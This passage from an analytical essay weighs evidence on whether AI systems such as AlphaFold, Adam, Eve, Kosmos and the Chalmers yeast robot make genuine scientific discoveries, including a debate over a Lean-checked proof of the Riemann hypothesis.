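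Rentosertib has gone much further. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. AI programs first identified the protein TNIK as a target, and a generative program then designed a molecule to block it. In the 2025 phase 2a trial, 71 patients at 22 sites in China took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. BiopharmaTrend reports that forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams a day and fell by 20.3 in those taking the placebo.

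These results are encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual cases could have made a large difference. By comparison, a phase 3 trial of nerandomilast, another drug for the same disease, included 1,177 patients over 52 weeks (AJMC, 2025). According to AJMC, rentosertib's effect on quality of life was "largely inconclusive". The investigators called for longer and larger trials, and rentosertib remains an experimental drug until one succeeds.

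Peking Union Medical College Hospital, which led the trial, called rentosertib "the world's first AI-discovered drug" in *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025). The trial's investigators claimed more narrowly in *AI Meets IPF* that theirs was the first clinical trial in which AI had both identified the target and designed the drug. They also acknowledged that scientists had long been investigating the target, TNIK. The molecule was new, though, so rentosertib has a stronger claim to novelty than halicin.

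In 2025 Robin, a group of language-model agents from Sam Rodriques's lab, FutureHouse, proposed treating dry macular degeneration with ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma. People with dry macular degeneration lose their central vision as cells that normally clear away debris at the back of the eye stop working. Robin suggested helping these cells to clear more debris, recommended drugs to try and analysed the results after people had done the experiments. Ripasudil made the cells take up more debris in the laboratory.

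Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, say that Robin proposed this "novel therapeutic use" independently. Both the novelty and the independence are open to dispute. Critics objected that earlier studies had already linked ROCK inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes ripasudil, to these cells and to macular degeneration. Bisht and colleagues include Robin among the systems for which people specified the problem and the criteria for success. Robin's remaining contribution is the choice of one drug from a class that researchers had already considered, which is close to the kind of inference Swanson made about fish oil. Ripasudil could still help patients, but tests on laboratory cells cannot show that it will, and it is not an established treatment for macular degeneration.

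### The four questions applied

| Result | Absent from earlier work? | Different in kind? | Does it hold up? | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME's crystals | Many probably are | Mostly variations on known structures | Confirmed for hundreds; doubtful for many others | Potentially, as a list of candidates |
| The A-Lab's compounds | Critics say none were | Mostly mixed versions of known compounds | 36 confirmed, by a standard that critics reject | As a demonstration of automation |
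| AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications | Yes, for a method that works on blocks of complex numbers | A better method of a familiar type | Yes; anyone can check the algebra | Slightly in practice, more as a test of the system |
| Halicin | The molecule was known; its use as an antibiotic was new | It seems to work in an unusual way | In the laboratory and in mice | Not yet |
| Rentosertib | The molecule was new; its target was known | A new way to treat the disease | In one small trial | Possibly a great deal, if larger trials succeed |
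| Robin's use of ripasudil | The specific proposal may have been; the general idea was not | A small step from earlier work | In laboratory cells | Unknown without a trial in patients |

GNoME, the A-Lab, the network that identified halicin and the programs behind rentosertib were all essentially specialised, but people chose the problem in each case. These results therefore would not refute the claim that autonomous discovery requires general intelligence, even if everyone agreed that they were new and important.

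The failures also give the claim little support. GNoME's calculations left out the tendency of similar elements to mix, and the A-Lab did not compare its products carefully enough with known substances. Cheetham and Seshadri recommend giving such systems more knowledge of solid-state chemistry. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, chemists who limited their own predictions to one well-understood family of compounds did far better than most. Of the 16 compounds they tried to make, 15 formed as predicted, and none had been in the literature.

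### Whether people meet the same standard

Human scientists often rediscover things too. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to exclude known compounds from their 34 targets, but learned from a later search that other people had already made three of them. One was in the main database of known crystals, but the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical". Five of the A-Lab's products are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. According to Leeman and colleagues, people have lost and rediscovered versions of it several times since, most recently at the A-Lab.

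Prize-winning discoveries also have precedents. Kary Mullis shared the 1993 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the polymerase chain reaction, but Kjell Kleppe and colleagues had described a similar way of copying DNA in 1971. Tu Youyou found her malaria drug in a plant that a fourth-century text had recommended for fevers. Most people rightly credit Mullis and Tu anyway, because Mullis turned the idea into a working method and Tu's team isolated a compound that saved many lives. If a precedent for the general idea disqualified Robin's proposal, it would disqualify their discoveries too. The important difference is that nobody has yet shown that Robin's proposal works in patients.

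The A-Lab's critics, though, seem to have applied the usual standard. A chemist who announced 41 new compounds would also have to show that they were not already known, and reviewers would object if most of them were.

One good reason to treat a language model differently is that its training data may include the earlier work. When it does, it is often impossible to tell whether the model derived the idea or reproduced it from that data.

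This is easier to check for a specialised system with limited training data. GNoME's candidates came from databases as they stood in March 2021. Of the 3,182 compositions since added to the Materials Project, 2,202 were also among GNoME's predictions, and 91% of those matches had the same structure. Scientists or other programs had found these crystals too, so GNoME was not their only discoverer. But it predicted them without having them in its training data, which is better evidence that it can make discoveries than a new prediction nobody has tested.

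## General-purpose agents and specialised systems in laboratory science

People chose the problems for GNoME, the A-Lab and the network that identified halicin. Other systems automate more of the research. Some run whole cycles of experiments in one narrow field, while others can work in any field that has suitable data. Their results give some idea of how much breadth has helped so far.

### AlphaFold

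AlphaFold uses a protein's amino acid sequence to predict the positions of the atoms in the folded protein, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. It begins by looking up similar sequences from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Positions that vary together across species are therefore probably close to each other in the folded protein, and the network uses many such clues to work out the shape.

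The developers trained the network on protein structures that laboratories had already determined, about 170,000 of which were in a public archive. The network predicted a structure, a program measured the error against the known one, and training adjusted the network to reduce that error. The developers also trained it on some of its own more confident predictions. People therefore specified the question, the data and the measure of success, and each user still chooses the protein.

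Within those limits, AlphaFold has been extremely productive. By 2022, Google DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Boltz-2 (2025), a free model from another group, estimates how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein. Researchers can use these newer models to answer more kinds of question than they could with the original AlphaFold, but they still have to choose the questions themselves.

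### Adam and Eve

The robot scientist Adam, which Ross King and his colleagues presented in 2009, chose its own hypotheses and experiments. Biologists knew that yeast carried out certain chemical reactions but did not know which genes coded for the enzymes responsible. Adam had a logical model of yeast metabolism covering about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and use. For each of these enzymes, it looked for yeast genes that resembled known genes for the same enzyme in other organisms.

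Adam tested each guess on yeast that lacked the gene. If the gene codes for the enzyme, adding a metabolite involved in the reaction it catalyses should affect this yeast differently from ordinary yeast. Adam's robots could start more than a thousand such experiments a day, and its software compared the growth curves.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 for which there was no previous evidence. Six others were already in the literature but missing from Adam's database. These rediscoveries suggest that the method works, because Adam reached the right answers without having them. Of the remaining two hypotheses, one was possibly a mistake and the other had too little support. King's team also checked by hand three genes that Adam had linked to an enzyme yeast uses to make lysine, an amino acid. The protein from each gene did carry out the enzyme's reaction, which may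 have solved a 50-year-old puzzle.

King's team said Adam needed no human intellectual input once they had set it up, but the setup itself was a large human contribution. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its biologists helped build the model of yeast metabolism and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. They also analysed Adam's hypotheses to see why human scientists had missed these genes. One likely reason was that yeast has several genes with overlapping functions, so removing one has little visible effect.

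King's second robot, Eve, looks for drugs (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015, *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*). It first tests a random part of its library of compounds and retests any that seem to work. It then fits a formula that predicts a compound's activity from its structure, and uses the formula to choose the next 64 compounds, favouring those with high predicted activity and those whose predicted activity is most uncertain.

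The tests use two strains of modified yeast. Engineers replace one of the yeast's enzymes with the matching enzyme from a parasite in the first strain and from humans in the second. A promising compound stops the first strain from growing but not the second. Each new test took about a month of one person's work and cost about $15,000.

Eve's best-known result is that TNP-470, a compound once investigated as a cancer drug, blocks an enzyme in the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. The parasite's enzyme was about 1,000 times as sensitive to it as the human one. Researchers had already shown that TNP-470 acts against a related malaria parasite and reduces infection in mice, so Eve had found a new target for a known antimalarial compound. Eve found this target by testing a whole library of about 1,600 existing drugs, without using its ability to choose which compounds to test. The evidence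 that choosing compounds saves money came from an economic model. The result is therefore a better example of fast automated testing than of a machine deciding what to test.

Williams and colleagues call Adam the first machine shown to have autonomously discovered new scientific knowledge. Kitano does not accept that either robot was autonomous and calls them "highly automated" special-purpose machines. Adam would probably reach level 3 on King's own scale, since people set its question, so it does not refute the necessity claim. But it formed hypotheses, tested them and drew conclusions from the results without a language model or any knowledge outside yeast biology.

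### Kosmos

Kosmos, which Edison Scientific announced in November 2025, is a group of general-purpose agents built on language models. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective, then some agents write code to analyse the data while others read papers (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). The agents share what they find through a "world model", a structured record that the system updates after each round and consults when choosing the next tasks. Earlier systems tended to lose coherence after a limited number of steps, but the shared record lets Kosmos run for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

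Experts checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found 79.4% accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but only 57.9% (11 of 19) for those that interpreted the results. The last figure is quite uncertain because the sample is small. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable ones.

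They report seven discoveries. Three reproduced human findings that Kosmos had not looked up:

- how the metabolism of mouse brains changes when the animals cool down
- how humidity during manufacture affects a type of solar cell
- how the number of connections per neuron varies in several species.

The third finding was already online, so it might have been in the language models' training data. The researchers repeated the run with models whose training data ended earlier, and the main results were the same.

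Mitchener and colleagues count the other four as new contributions, although two mainly added support to existing findings. One of these concerned a protein that may protect the heart from scarring, and the other concerned a genetic variant that protects against type 2 diabetes. A third was a method for estimating when a particular change happens during Alzheimer's disease.

Only the fourth was a discovery that the people who had collected and analysed the data had missed. It concerned neurons in the entorhinal cortex, one of the first parts of the brain that Alzheimer's affects. As mice aged, these neurons made less of several flippases, enzymes that keep a certain fatty molecule on the inside of the cell membrane. On the outside, the molecule signals the brain's immune cells to eat the neuron. Kosmos proposed that the loss of flippases makes the neurons vulnerable. Researchers found the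 same decline in a second set of mouse data and a similar trend in human brain tissue. The proposal is plausible, but all of this evidence is correlational. A proper test would require changing flippase levels in living neurons.

People contributed at the start and end of the process. For three of the seven discoveries, preliminary runs had given different results when researchers prepared the data differently. The direction of the research also depends on how the scientist words the objective. Afterwards, experts have to pick out the valuable findings, and Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable way to automate this.

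Kosmos can't run experiments, but another general-purpose system has run them with human volunteers. Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, gave a group of agents three established psychological tests to use. The agents proposed hypotheses, collected data online from 288 people, analysed the answers and wrote three papers. Each study took 17 hours of processing on average and cost about $114, excluding the roughly $4,500 paid to the volunteers, whose data all three studies used. In none of the studies did the agents find the relationship they were looking for. For example, people with more precise visual memories were not noticeably better at rotating shapes in their heads. Negative results can be useful, but these provide little evidence about whether the agents can find fruitful questions.

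### The Chalmers system

King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has since combined the two approaches by adding language models and automated reasoning to Eve. The university announced the results in September 2026, and *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes them in detail.

The system started with a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast. A logic program searched it for patterns, and a statistical model linked these to amino acid levels measured in thousands of yeast strains. One pattern linked poor resistance to lithium with low levels of the amino acid arginine, which suggested that adding arginine would help yeast survive lithium. The system produced 1,933 hypotheses and prioritised those with the strongest statistical links.

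A language model, GPT-4o, then wrote several plans for testing each chosen hypothesis. A second agent picked the best plan, and a third turned it into instructions for the robots. The robots grew the yeast for 20 hours and measured its growth and chemistry. As a control, each experiment also included a second amino acid that was expected not to have the predicted effect.

The researchers report on nine hypotheses, one of which they checked against data they already had.

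| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Arginine makes yeast more sensitive to caffeine | Confirmed |
| Glutamate makes yeast more sensitive to spermine | Confirmed, but glutamate did not clearly build up in the cells as expected |
| Aminoadipate protects yeast from formic acid | Partial protection, but aminoadipate did not build up as expected |
| Glutamate makes yeast more sensitive to formic acid | The opposite happened |
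| Glutamine protects yeast from acetic acid | The opposite happened |
| Lysine makes yeast more sensitive to concentrated sugar | The opposite happened |
| Arginine protects yeast from lithium | No clear effect |
| Proline protects yeast from lactic acid | No clear effect |
| Proline makes yeast more sensitive to formic acid | No clear effect |

The aminoadipate hypothesis followed a failed prediction about glutamate. Glutamate did not affect yeast in formic acid as predicted, so the system analysed the chemistry of those cells to find which substances were associated with better growth. Aminoadipate ranked highest among those the laboratory had in stock, and a new experiment showed that it gave some protection. The system had completed a full loop from a failed prediction to a new hypothesis and a successful test. The evidence is not very strong, because aminoadipate and formic acid are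 each highly toxic to yeast. When one has already stopped most of the growth, adding the other can reduce growth only a little further, and this smaller effect can look like protection.

People prepared the stock solutions, sometimes carried plates between machines, moved files between unconnected computers, and checked each plan for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that people's only intellectual input was to define the system's scope and limits. That fairly describes the daily work, but the scope was narrow. Nearly every hypothesis was that more of one substance would change how well yeast tolerates another. In the university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) quotes King as saying that human scientists remain essential for setting priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results.

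The language models mainly turned hypotheses into experiments and did not produce the hypotheses. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that rule-based programs could have replaced the models in some steps. Writing and testing such programs would have taken time and expertise, so at least in this project, a general-purpose model mostly saved engineers work. The models also suggested biological mechanisms, but the researchers made little use of them. When a hypothesis combined several conditions, the models sometimes confused the direction of an effect.

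### Tests of whole projects

Doug Downey and his colleagues at the Allen Institute found in 2025 that agents were much better at parts of a research project than at whole projects. The institute's test, described in *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), has more than 2,400 problems, but only 80 of its test problems ask for a whole project. All 80 are computer science projects that an agent can carry out in software. People often quote the figures as if they applied to all of science, but an agent that did badly on these projects might do better or worse in a laboratory.

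The 70% figure is roughly the share of steps that the better agents completed within a project, according to *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Scientific American presented it as the success rate on specific tasks. On the harder 40 projects, the best of the original agents completed every required step only 3% of the time, and most of the others never did.

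Li and colleagues tested their own system, Qiushi Engine, on the same 40 projects in 2026, using a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The system fully completed four projects, or 10%, and met 82% of the requirements, at a cost of about $15 per project. Another language model graded the work. The projects had an average of 12.7 requirements each. If an agent met each requirement independently with a probability of 82%, it would complete about 8% of projects, close to the actual 10%. On the same assumption, it would need to meet about 95% of the requirements to complete half of the projects.

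A low completion rate can therefore come from ordinary unreliability, and making each step modestly more reliable can raise the rate a great deal. Many of the requirements that Qiushi Engine missed were matters of thoroughness, such as repeating a run or removing one part of a method to see whether it mattered. Some projects needed an external model that the system could not load. None of this suggests that the system lacked an ability that only general intelligence could supply. But the projects came with a hypothesis, the variables to measure and the comparisons to make, so people and programs had already done much of the difficult part.

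*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents less help. The researchers took the central questions of two good unpublished papers on AI, so the answers could not be in the agents' training data. They gave leading agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan mention rejected papers from this same test, so it should not count twice as evidence of a chasm between checkable and open-ended work.

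Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had spent months on their own answers and may have preferred their own approach. Even so, this is one of the most informative tests so far. People supplied a good question and the agents could write the necessary code, so the difficulty must have been in deciding what evidence would answer the question.

Newer models may do better than the ones in this July 2026 test. But choosing efficient experiments is only part of answering a research question, so an agent could become good at it and still produce a paper that experts reject.

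The choice of experiments matters because the practical version of the necessity claim holds that a narrow system would waste nearly all of its experiments. The test involved only general-purpose models, so it does not show whether a specialised system could choose well. Eve, a specialised system, tries to do so with its method of choosing compounds.

In both tests, somebody else set the research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that finds its own question after people name a research area in a sentence or two. It produced five papers without further human input on the research. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop standard but below main-conference standard, and rated their novelty and generality low. Nobody compared these ratings with human ones. If they are roughly right, a general-purpose agent can already work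 at about level 4 on King's scale, but it chooses questions that do not matter much.

### Breadth, autonomy, errors and depth

| System | Breadth | What the machine decided | Cost of an error | Depth of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Structures of proteins | Only the answer | A wasted experiment, if the user trusts a wrong structure | Accurate shapes, with no account of how proteins fold |
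| Adam | Genes for yeast enzymes | Hypotheses, experiments and whether each hypothesis held | Up to five days of robot time | New facts within an existing framework |
| Eve, in 2015 | Compounds that act on chosen enzymes | Which compounds to test, in one of its modes | A repeated test | A new target for a known compound |
| Kosmos | Any field with suitable data | Analyses, reading and hypotheses | Experts' time | Proposed mechanisms that still need experiments |
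| Chalmers system | How nutrients affect yeast under stress | Hypotheses and experiments | About a day of robot time | New interactions, mostly without a confirmed mechanism |

Systems that work across more fields have not so far been more autonomous. Kosmos can work on both solar cells and neurons, but a scientist has to give it data and an objective each time. The Chalmers system works only on yeast, yet it generated its own hypotheses, had them tested and used one result to choose another experiment. One reason is that it is much easier to connect a machine to all the equipment it needs when every experiment involves growing yeast in small wells.

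The systems also differ in who has to find their mistakes. A Kosmos report contains three or four findings with about 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims. At the measured accuracy, roughly 15 to 21 of them would be wrong, and an expert would have to find out which. Most of the Chalmers system's predictions failed, but it identified the failures through its own experiments. A narrow system that can test its ideas may therefore need less human judgement than a broad one that cannot, even if the narrow system's ideas are worse.

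Unlike data analysis, a badly planned physical experiment could injure someone. A robot that can only combine yeast with approved compounds is fairly easy to make safe, yet the Chalmers researchers still had people check the language model's plans. A system free to propose any experiment in chemistry would need much closer supervision. Laboratories therefore have a reason to prefer narrow systems even when a general one is more capable.

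Kosmos produced a deeper hypothesis than Adam could. Adam could only propose that a certain gene makes a certain enzyme, whereas Kosmos's flippase hypothesis connects ageing, the chemistry of cell membranes and the behaviour of immune cells. Nobody had told Kosmos to look for that kind of explanation, which is evidence that a broadly trained system can find connections that a fixed form of hypothesis would exclude. However, all the connections were within biology, so a system trained only on biology might also have found them. None of the five systems has yet made a discovery that comes close to meeting Nordén's three criteria for a Nobel prize.

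### A general-purpose model with specialised tools

Many agents now use specialised systems as tools. *AI for Biologists* (2026) explains that a common standard has made this much easier since late 2024. A developer can adapt a specialised model once, and any compatible agent can then use it. In the Virtual Lab project, language-model agents acting as a lead investigator and several specialist scientists designed nanobodies, small fragments of antibodies, to bind to the virus that causes COVID-19. They relied on specialised programs, including a version of AlphaFold, to evaluate the candidates.

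A defender of the necessity claim can argue that the general-purpose model took over decisions that AlphaFold had left to people. AlphaFold could already predict structures, but a person had to decide which proteins to look at and what to do with the predictions. An opponent can reply that breadth alone was not enough, since the agents still needed AlphaFold. Adam's software had connected hypotheses, experiments and conclusions in 2009 without any general-purpose model.

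The success of such a combination, like that of Gomes's Coscientist, can't refute the claim. Supporting the claim would require showing that a narrow coordinator could not do the same job. Researchers could test this by keeping the tools and robots the same, replacing the language model with a program that knows only the relevant field, and comparing the results. Brunnsåker and colleagues did not try this, but their remark about rule-based programs suggests that the replacement would have worked for at least some steps in their laboratory. They also suggest that language models tailored to scientific discovery might allow more sophisticated hypotheses, which would be surprising if breadth were essential. For now, tool use is better evidence that general-purpose models are an easy way to connect specialised systems than that they are the only way.

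Kosmos's study of heart scarring shows what a general-purpose coordinator can add. The data recorded many extremely small probabilities as zero, which contributed to the failure of one planned analysis. Kosmos moved on to a different method without repairing the first, and identified the same protein as the human researchers. A fixed sequence of programs might have stopped at the failure. But both methods are standard in genetics, so a specialised program could have included the second as a backup.

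The same run also shows the limits of such a coordinator. Kosmos suggested that a genetic variant works by disrupting a particular binding site, but people had to point out that the databases that predict such sites do not list one there. Some training methods could make such errors more common. *AI for Biologists* describes one in which a specialised biology model scores a language model's answers, and the language model learns to give answers that score well, so it also learns the specialised model's mistakes. One of the better reasons to put a general-purpose model in charge is that it might detect a tool's errors, but a model trained this way is less likely to do so.

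## Reclassifying successes as tools or search

Many people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a pattern known as the AI effect. People often quote the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, called it an "odd paradox" that people treat programs that work as ordinary software, which leaves AI researchers with only the problems they haven't solved. Reading printed text, for example, used to be a central problem in AI and is now a routine function of scanners.

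The AI effect could make the necessity claim impossible to refute if its defenders can always deny that a program's result was a discovery. Suppose a program that knows only immunology chooses its own question and finds a treatment worth a Nobel prize. A defender could concede that discovery does not need general intelligence, much as Hofstadter did with chess. But the defender could also say that the program was only a tool, or had only searched, and so had discovered nothing.

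The reply is sometimes right, though, because people also overestimate machines. In the 1960s, some users of ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, reportedly thought it understood them. Mathematicians were also correcting a mistake when they pointed out that GPT-5 had found published solutions to Erdős's problems instead of solving them.

A reclassification is fair if people stated its criterion before the result, or if it identifies something people did that the machine did not. So much has been written about intelligence that a critic can find an old quotation to support almost any criterion, so it matters whether the critic or the field had actually been using it. The human contribution also has to be a significant part of the work, because people always do something, even if they only start the program. A fair criterion can still be wrong, as Hofstadter's view of chess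 was, although he stated it 18 years before Deep Blue's victory.

### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry

Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The award does not help decide whether AlphaFold made discoveries or was only a tool, because machines cannot win the prize. That rule is older than AlphaFold and would exclude even a machine that had done everything by itself.

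It was fair to honour AlphaFold's makers, and the better reason is that they, rather than AlphaFold, chose the question, designed the network and decided how to train it.

AlphaFold may still have discovered something. Working out the shape of a particular protein is a separate achievement from building the program. The user chooses the protein, but the program may predict a shape that neither the user nor the program's makers knew. Duede and Friedman point out in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that a prediction can be a discovery. The 2013 Nobel Prize in Physics went to François Englert and Peter Higgs for the "theoretical discovery" of a mechanism that helps explain the mass of particles, which experiments later supported.

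A newer prize follows the same pattern. *四位科学家获首届“AI赋能科学发现奖”* (冯, 2026) reports that four researchers received the first award for AI-enabled discovery from Nature's awards programme and the consultancy unit BCG X in November. One of them, Michael Skinnider of Princeton University, uses AI to identify unknown molecules in the human body. The organisers created the award for researchers who use AI responsibly, so winning it doesn't show whether a researcher's program made a discovery.

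### Two laureates on AI as a tool

Karl Deisseroth and Georg Nagel shared the 2026 Nobel Prize in Medicine for optogenetics, a way of controlling nerve signals with light. On 6 December they welcomed AI as a new beginning for science, as long as researchers use it as a tool and do not rely on it entirely (Geo News, *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates*, 2026). Nagel said people have to interpret AI's answers and "check if this is really true".

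This is mainly advice to scientists, and neither laureate was denying that a particular result was a discovery. If someone did use it that way, the objection would be stronger against Robin, the system that proposed ripasudil for macular degeneration, because people carried out its experiments. It would be weaker against the Chalmers yeast system, which tested its own predictions and showed that most were wrong.

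Human discoverers also depend on others to check and interpret their findings. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a doctoral student, noticed regular bursts in the recordings from a new radio telescope. She could not explain them, and Antony Hewish and others worked out that they came from a new kind of object, a pulsar. Hewish received a Nobel prize and she did not, but she is widely regarded as the discoverer.

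*노벨상 수상자들이 본 AI 과학혁명…“결국 책임은 인간 몫”* (송, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a group of scientists, including three Nobel laureates, called AI a powerful tool and said that responsibility for its results stays with the people who design and use it. That is a sensible rule for running a laboratory, but the person responsible for a project need not be the one who makes the discovery. Hewish supervised Bell Burnell's work, but she was the one who noticed the signal.

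Deisseroth's other remarks give AI a larger role than the word "tool" suggests. He said that once people know something is understandable, they can take the time to understand it. A machine might then reach an answer first, and people would work to understand it afterward. Mathematicians are in roughly this position with the Riemann hypothesis.

### Why a checked proof may not be enough

Lean has confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. In December 2026, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the result was still not what mathematicians should want from a proof.

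De Toffoli and Duede argue that for most of history, people could prove a new theorem only if they grasped the ideas that made it true. Other mathematicians could then learn and build on those ideas. A proof also gave its readers a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle each reader could work through it alone. De Toffoli and Duede think a proof can do all this only if people can understand and share it.

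De Toffoli and Duede then consider why mathematicians trust ordinary proofs, which often contain gaps and small mistakes. The standard answer is that someone could in principle expand a good proof into a formal one, with every step explicit. This makes formal proofs look like the ideal and ordinary ones like convenient summaries. They suggest that the large number of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider that ideal.

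The Riemann proof shows why they might. After its release, Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Reading the proof's 17 million lines of code at one line a minute would take about 32 years without a break. In practice, mathematicians who accept the theorem are trusting the programs that checked it and the people who compared the formal statement with the intended one.

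De Toffoli and Duede also warn that formal proofs are "no panacea for error". An earlier paper, *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026), gives the example of an early attempt to formalise quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers. The definition of "prime" was so faulty that no number met it. The computer accepted the proof only because any statement about all primes is true if there are no primes.

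Even with the right definitions, a formal proof confirms a theorem and not any particular argument for it, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. For example, this common argument that there is no largest prime is faulty. Suppose *N* is the largest. Multiply all the whole numbers up to *N* and add 1. No number from 2 to *N* divides the result, so the result is a larger prime. The last step is wrong. If *N* is 5, the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. Lean can prove that there is no largest prime, but that does not make this argument valid.

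DeDeo and Duede therefore want a formal proof to follow the reasoning of the human one. In February 2026, a company's AI tools unexpectedly finished formalising a proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions. They quote the mathematician Jeremy Avigad, who called the formalisation on its own "close to worthless" because nobody had doubted the theorem. The people working on it had wanted to understand the proof better and to build a library for later work.

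The Riemann case is different because nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true. The Lean proof settled that, and volunteers had checked the formal statement, so an error like the one about primes is very unlikely. De Toffoli does not object to help from machines as such. In *Proofs for a Price* (2024), she argued that mathematicians need help with checking because they are fallible. The remaining objection is mainly about understanding.

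The part about trust is weaker, because mathematicians have long relied on one another's word. When Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, one observer estimated that only a tenth of 1% of mathematicians were qualified to evaluate it. Others accepted it largely because of his reputation and that of the people whose work he used (Horgan 1993, *The Death of Proof*). That version turned out to have a serious gap, which Wiles later repaired with Richard Taylor.

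De Toffoli and Duede could answer that experts were able to read Wiles's proof, find the gap and learn from the repair. That is a real advantage, but experts may eventually be able to study the Riemann proof in the same way. Maddmaths!'s *Ipotesi di Riemann* (2026) reports that people were already reconstructing the argument in ordinary language two days after its release. According to Torres, Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

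### Complaints that came before the proof

Mathematicians have argued about computer proofs since at least 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions always differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check more cases than anyone could by hand, and many mathematicians disliked it. Some of the resistance faded as mathematicians grew used to such proofs. An archived online discussion, *computer proofs*, describes a later proof by Clement Lam that involved 100 trillion cases and met little opposition.

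Several people had already imagined the Riemann case. In 1993 the mathematician Ronald Graham said it would be very discouraging to ask a computer about the Riemann hypothesis and hear, "Yes, it is true, but you won't be able to understand the proof" (University of St Andrews' *Quotations Ronald Graham*). Fernandez Breton (2018), in *FOM Digest, Vol 188, Issue 25*, wrote that a computer-checked proof of it that nobody understood would probably not be very valuable, and compared it to the four-colour proof. In March 2026 the blog *Computational Complexity* asked readers whether such a proof would satisfy them if it showed that P ≠ NP, meaning that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

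The complaint that the Riemann proof gives people little insight is fair, because mathematicians were applying the same criterion decades earlier to human work that relied on computers.

The stronger claim, that the Lean code is not a proof at all, is harder to defend. Graham and Fernandez Breton both called the thing they imagined a proof. In March 2026 DeDeo and Duede wrote that some of AlphaProof's output had no clear connection to human reasoning, but they still counted it among "valid proofs". De Toffoli and Duede themselves begin by saying that AI "is proving a lot of important mathematical conjectures", so the quotation marks in their title may overstate their view. Terence Tao made much the same case in a summer 2026 lecture without redefining anything. He wanted mathematicians to focus less on being first and more on giving each result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

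Nor would Alpöge's guidance make it fair to deny Claude credit, since he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

### Whether a machine can be a discoverer

Duede believes machines can make discoveries, although he thinks the Riemann proof falls short as a proof. These views are compatible because a machine could discover that a theorem is true without giving people a satisfying explanation of why it is true.

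Duede and Friedman are replying to philosophers who say that a discoverer needs certain mental abilities. Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini, for example, says a discoverer must be competent in the field and have some awareness of that competence. Her requirement would explain why few people say that the Chinese farmers who dug up pieces of the Terracotta Army in 1974 made a scientific discovery. The farmers did not know what they had found, and archaeologists had to work it out.

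Duede and Friedman answer with the example of Bell Burnell, who could not explain the pulsar signal either. They propose that a discoverer is whoever reveals a gap in knowledge or bridges one. Bell Burnell revealed a gap by following up a signal that did not fit, whereas the farmers only hit some pottery while digging a well.

Duede and Friedman's main example of a machine that bridged a gap concerns bin packing. Items must be packed as they arrive into bins of a fixed size, using as few bins as possible. A standard rule puts each item where it leaves the least space. If an item of size 4 arrives when one bin has 5 units left and another has 8, the rule chooses the first bin and leaves 1 unit that may never be filled. Researchers used a language model in a loop like AlphaEvolve's to look for better rules. After about a million rounds, this produced a rule that packs bins tightly but tends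 to avoid leaving small, useless spaces. Duede and Friedman credit the AI system with discovering the rule. It would be fair to deny the system credit for the problem and the scoring method, which people chose, but not for the rule.

Duede and Friedman exclude calculators because calculators only speed up work that people could in principle already do. That reason doesn't exclude telescopes. Galileo could not have found Jupiter's moons without one, yet nobody says the telescope discovered them. Duede and Friedman say that the AI systems, unlike a calculator, "figured out" how to bridge the gap. That seems right, but figuring something out sounds like one of the mental abilities they wanted their account to do without.

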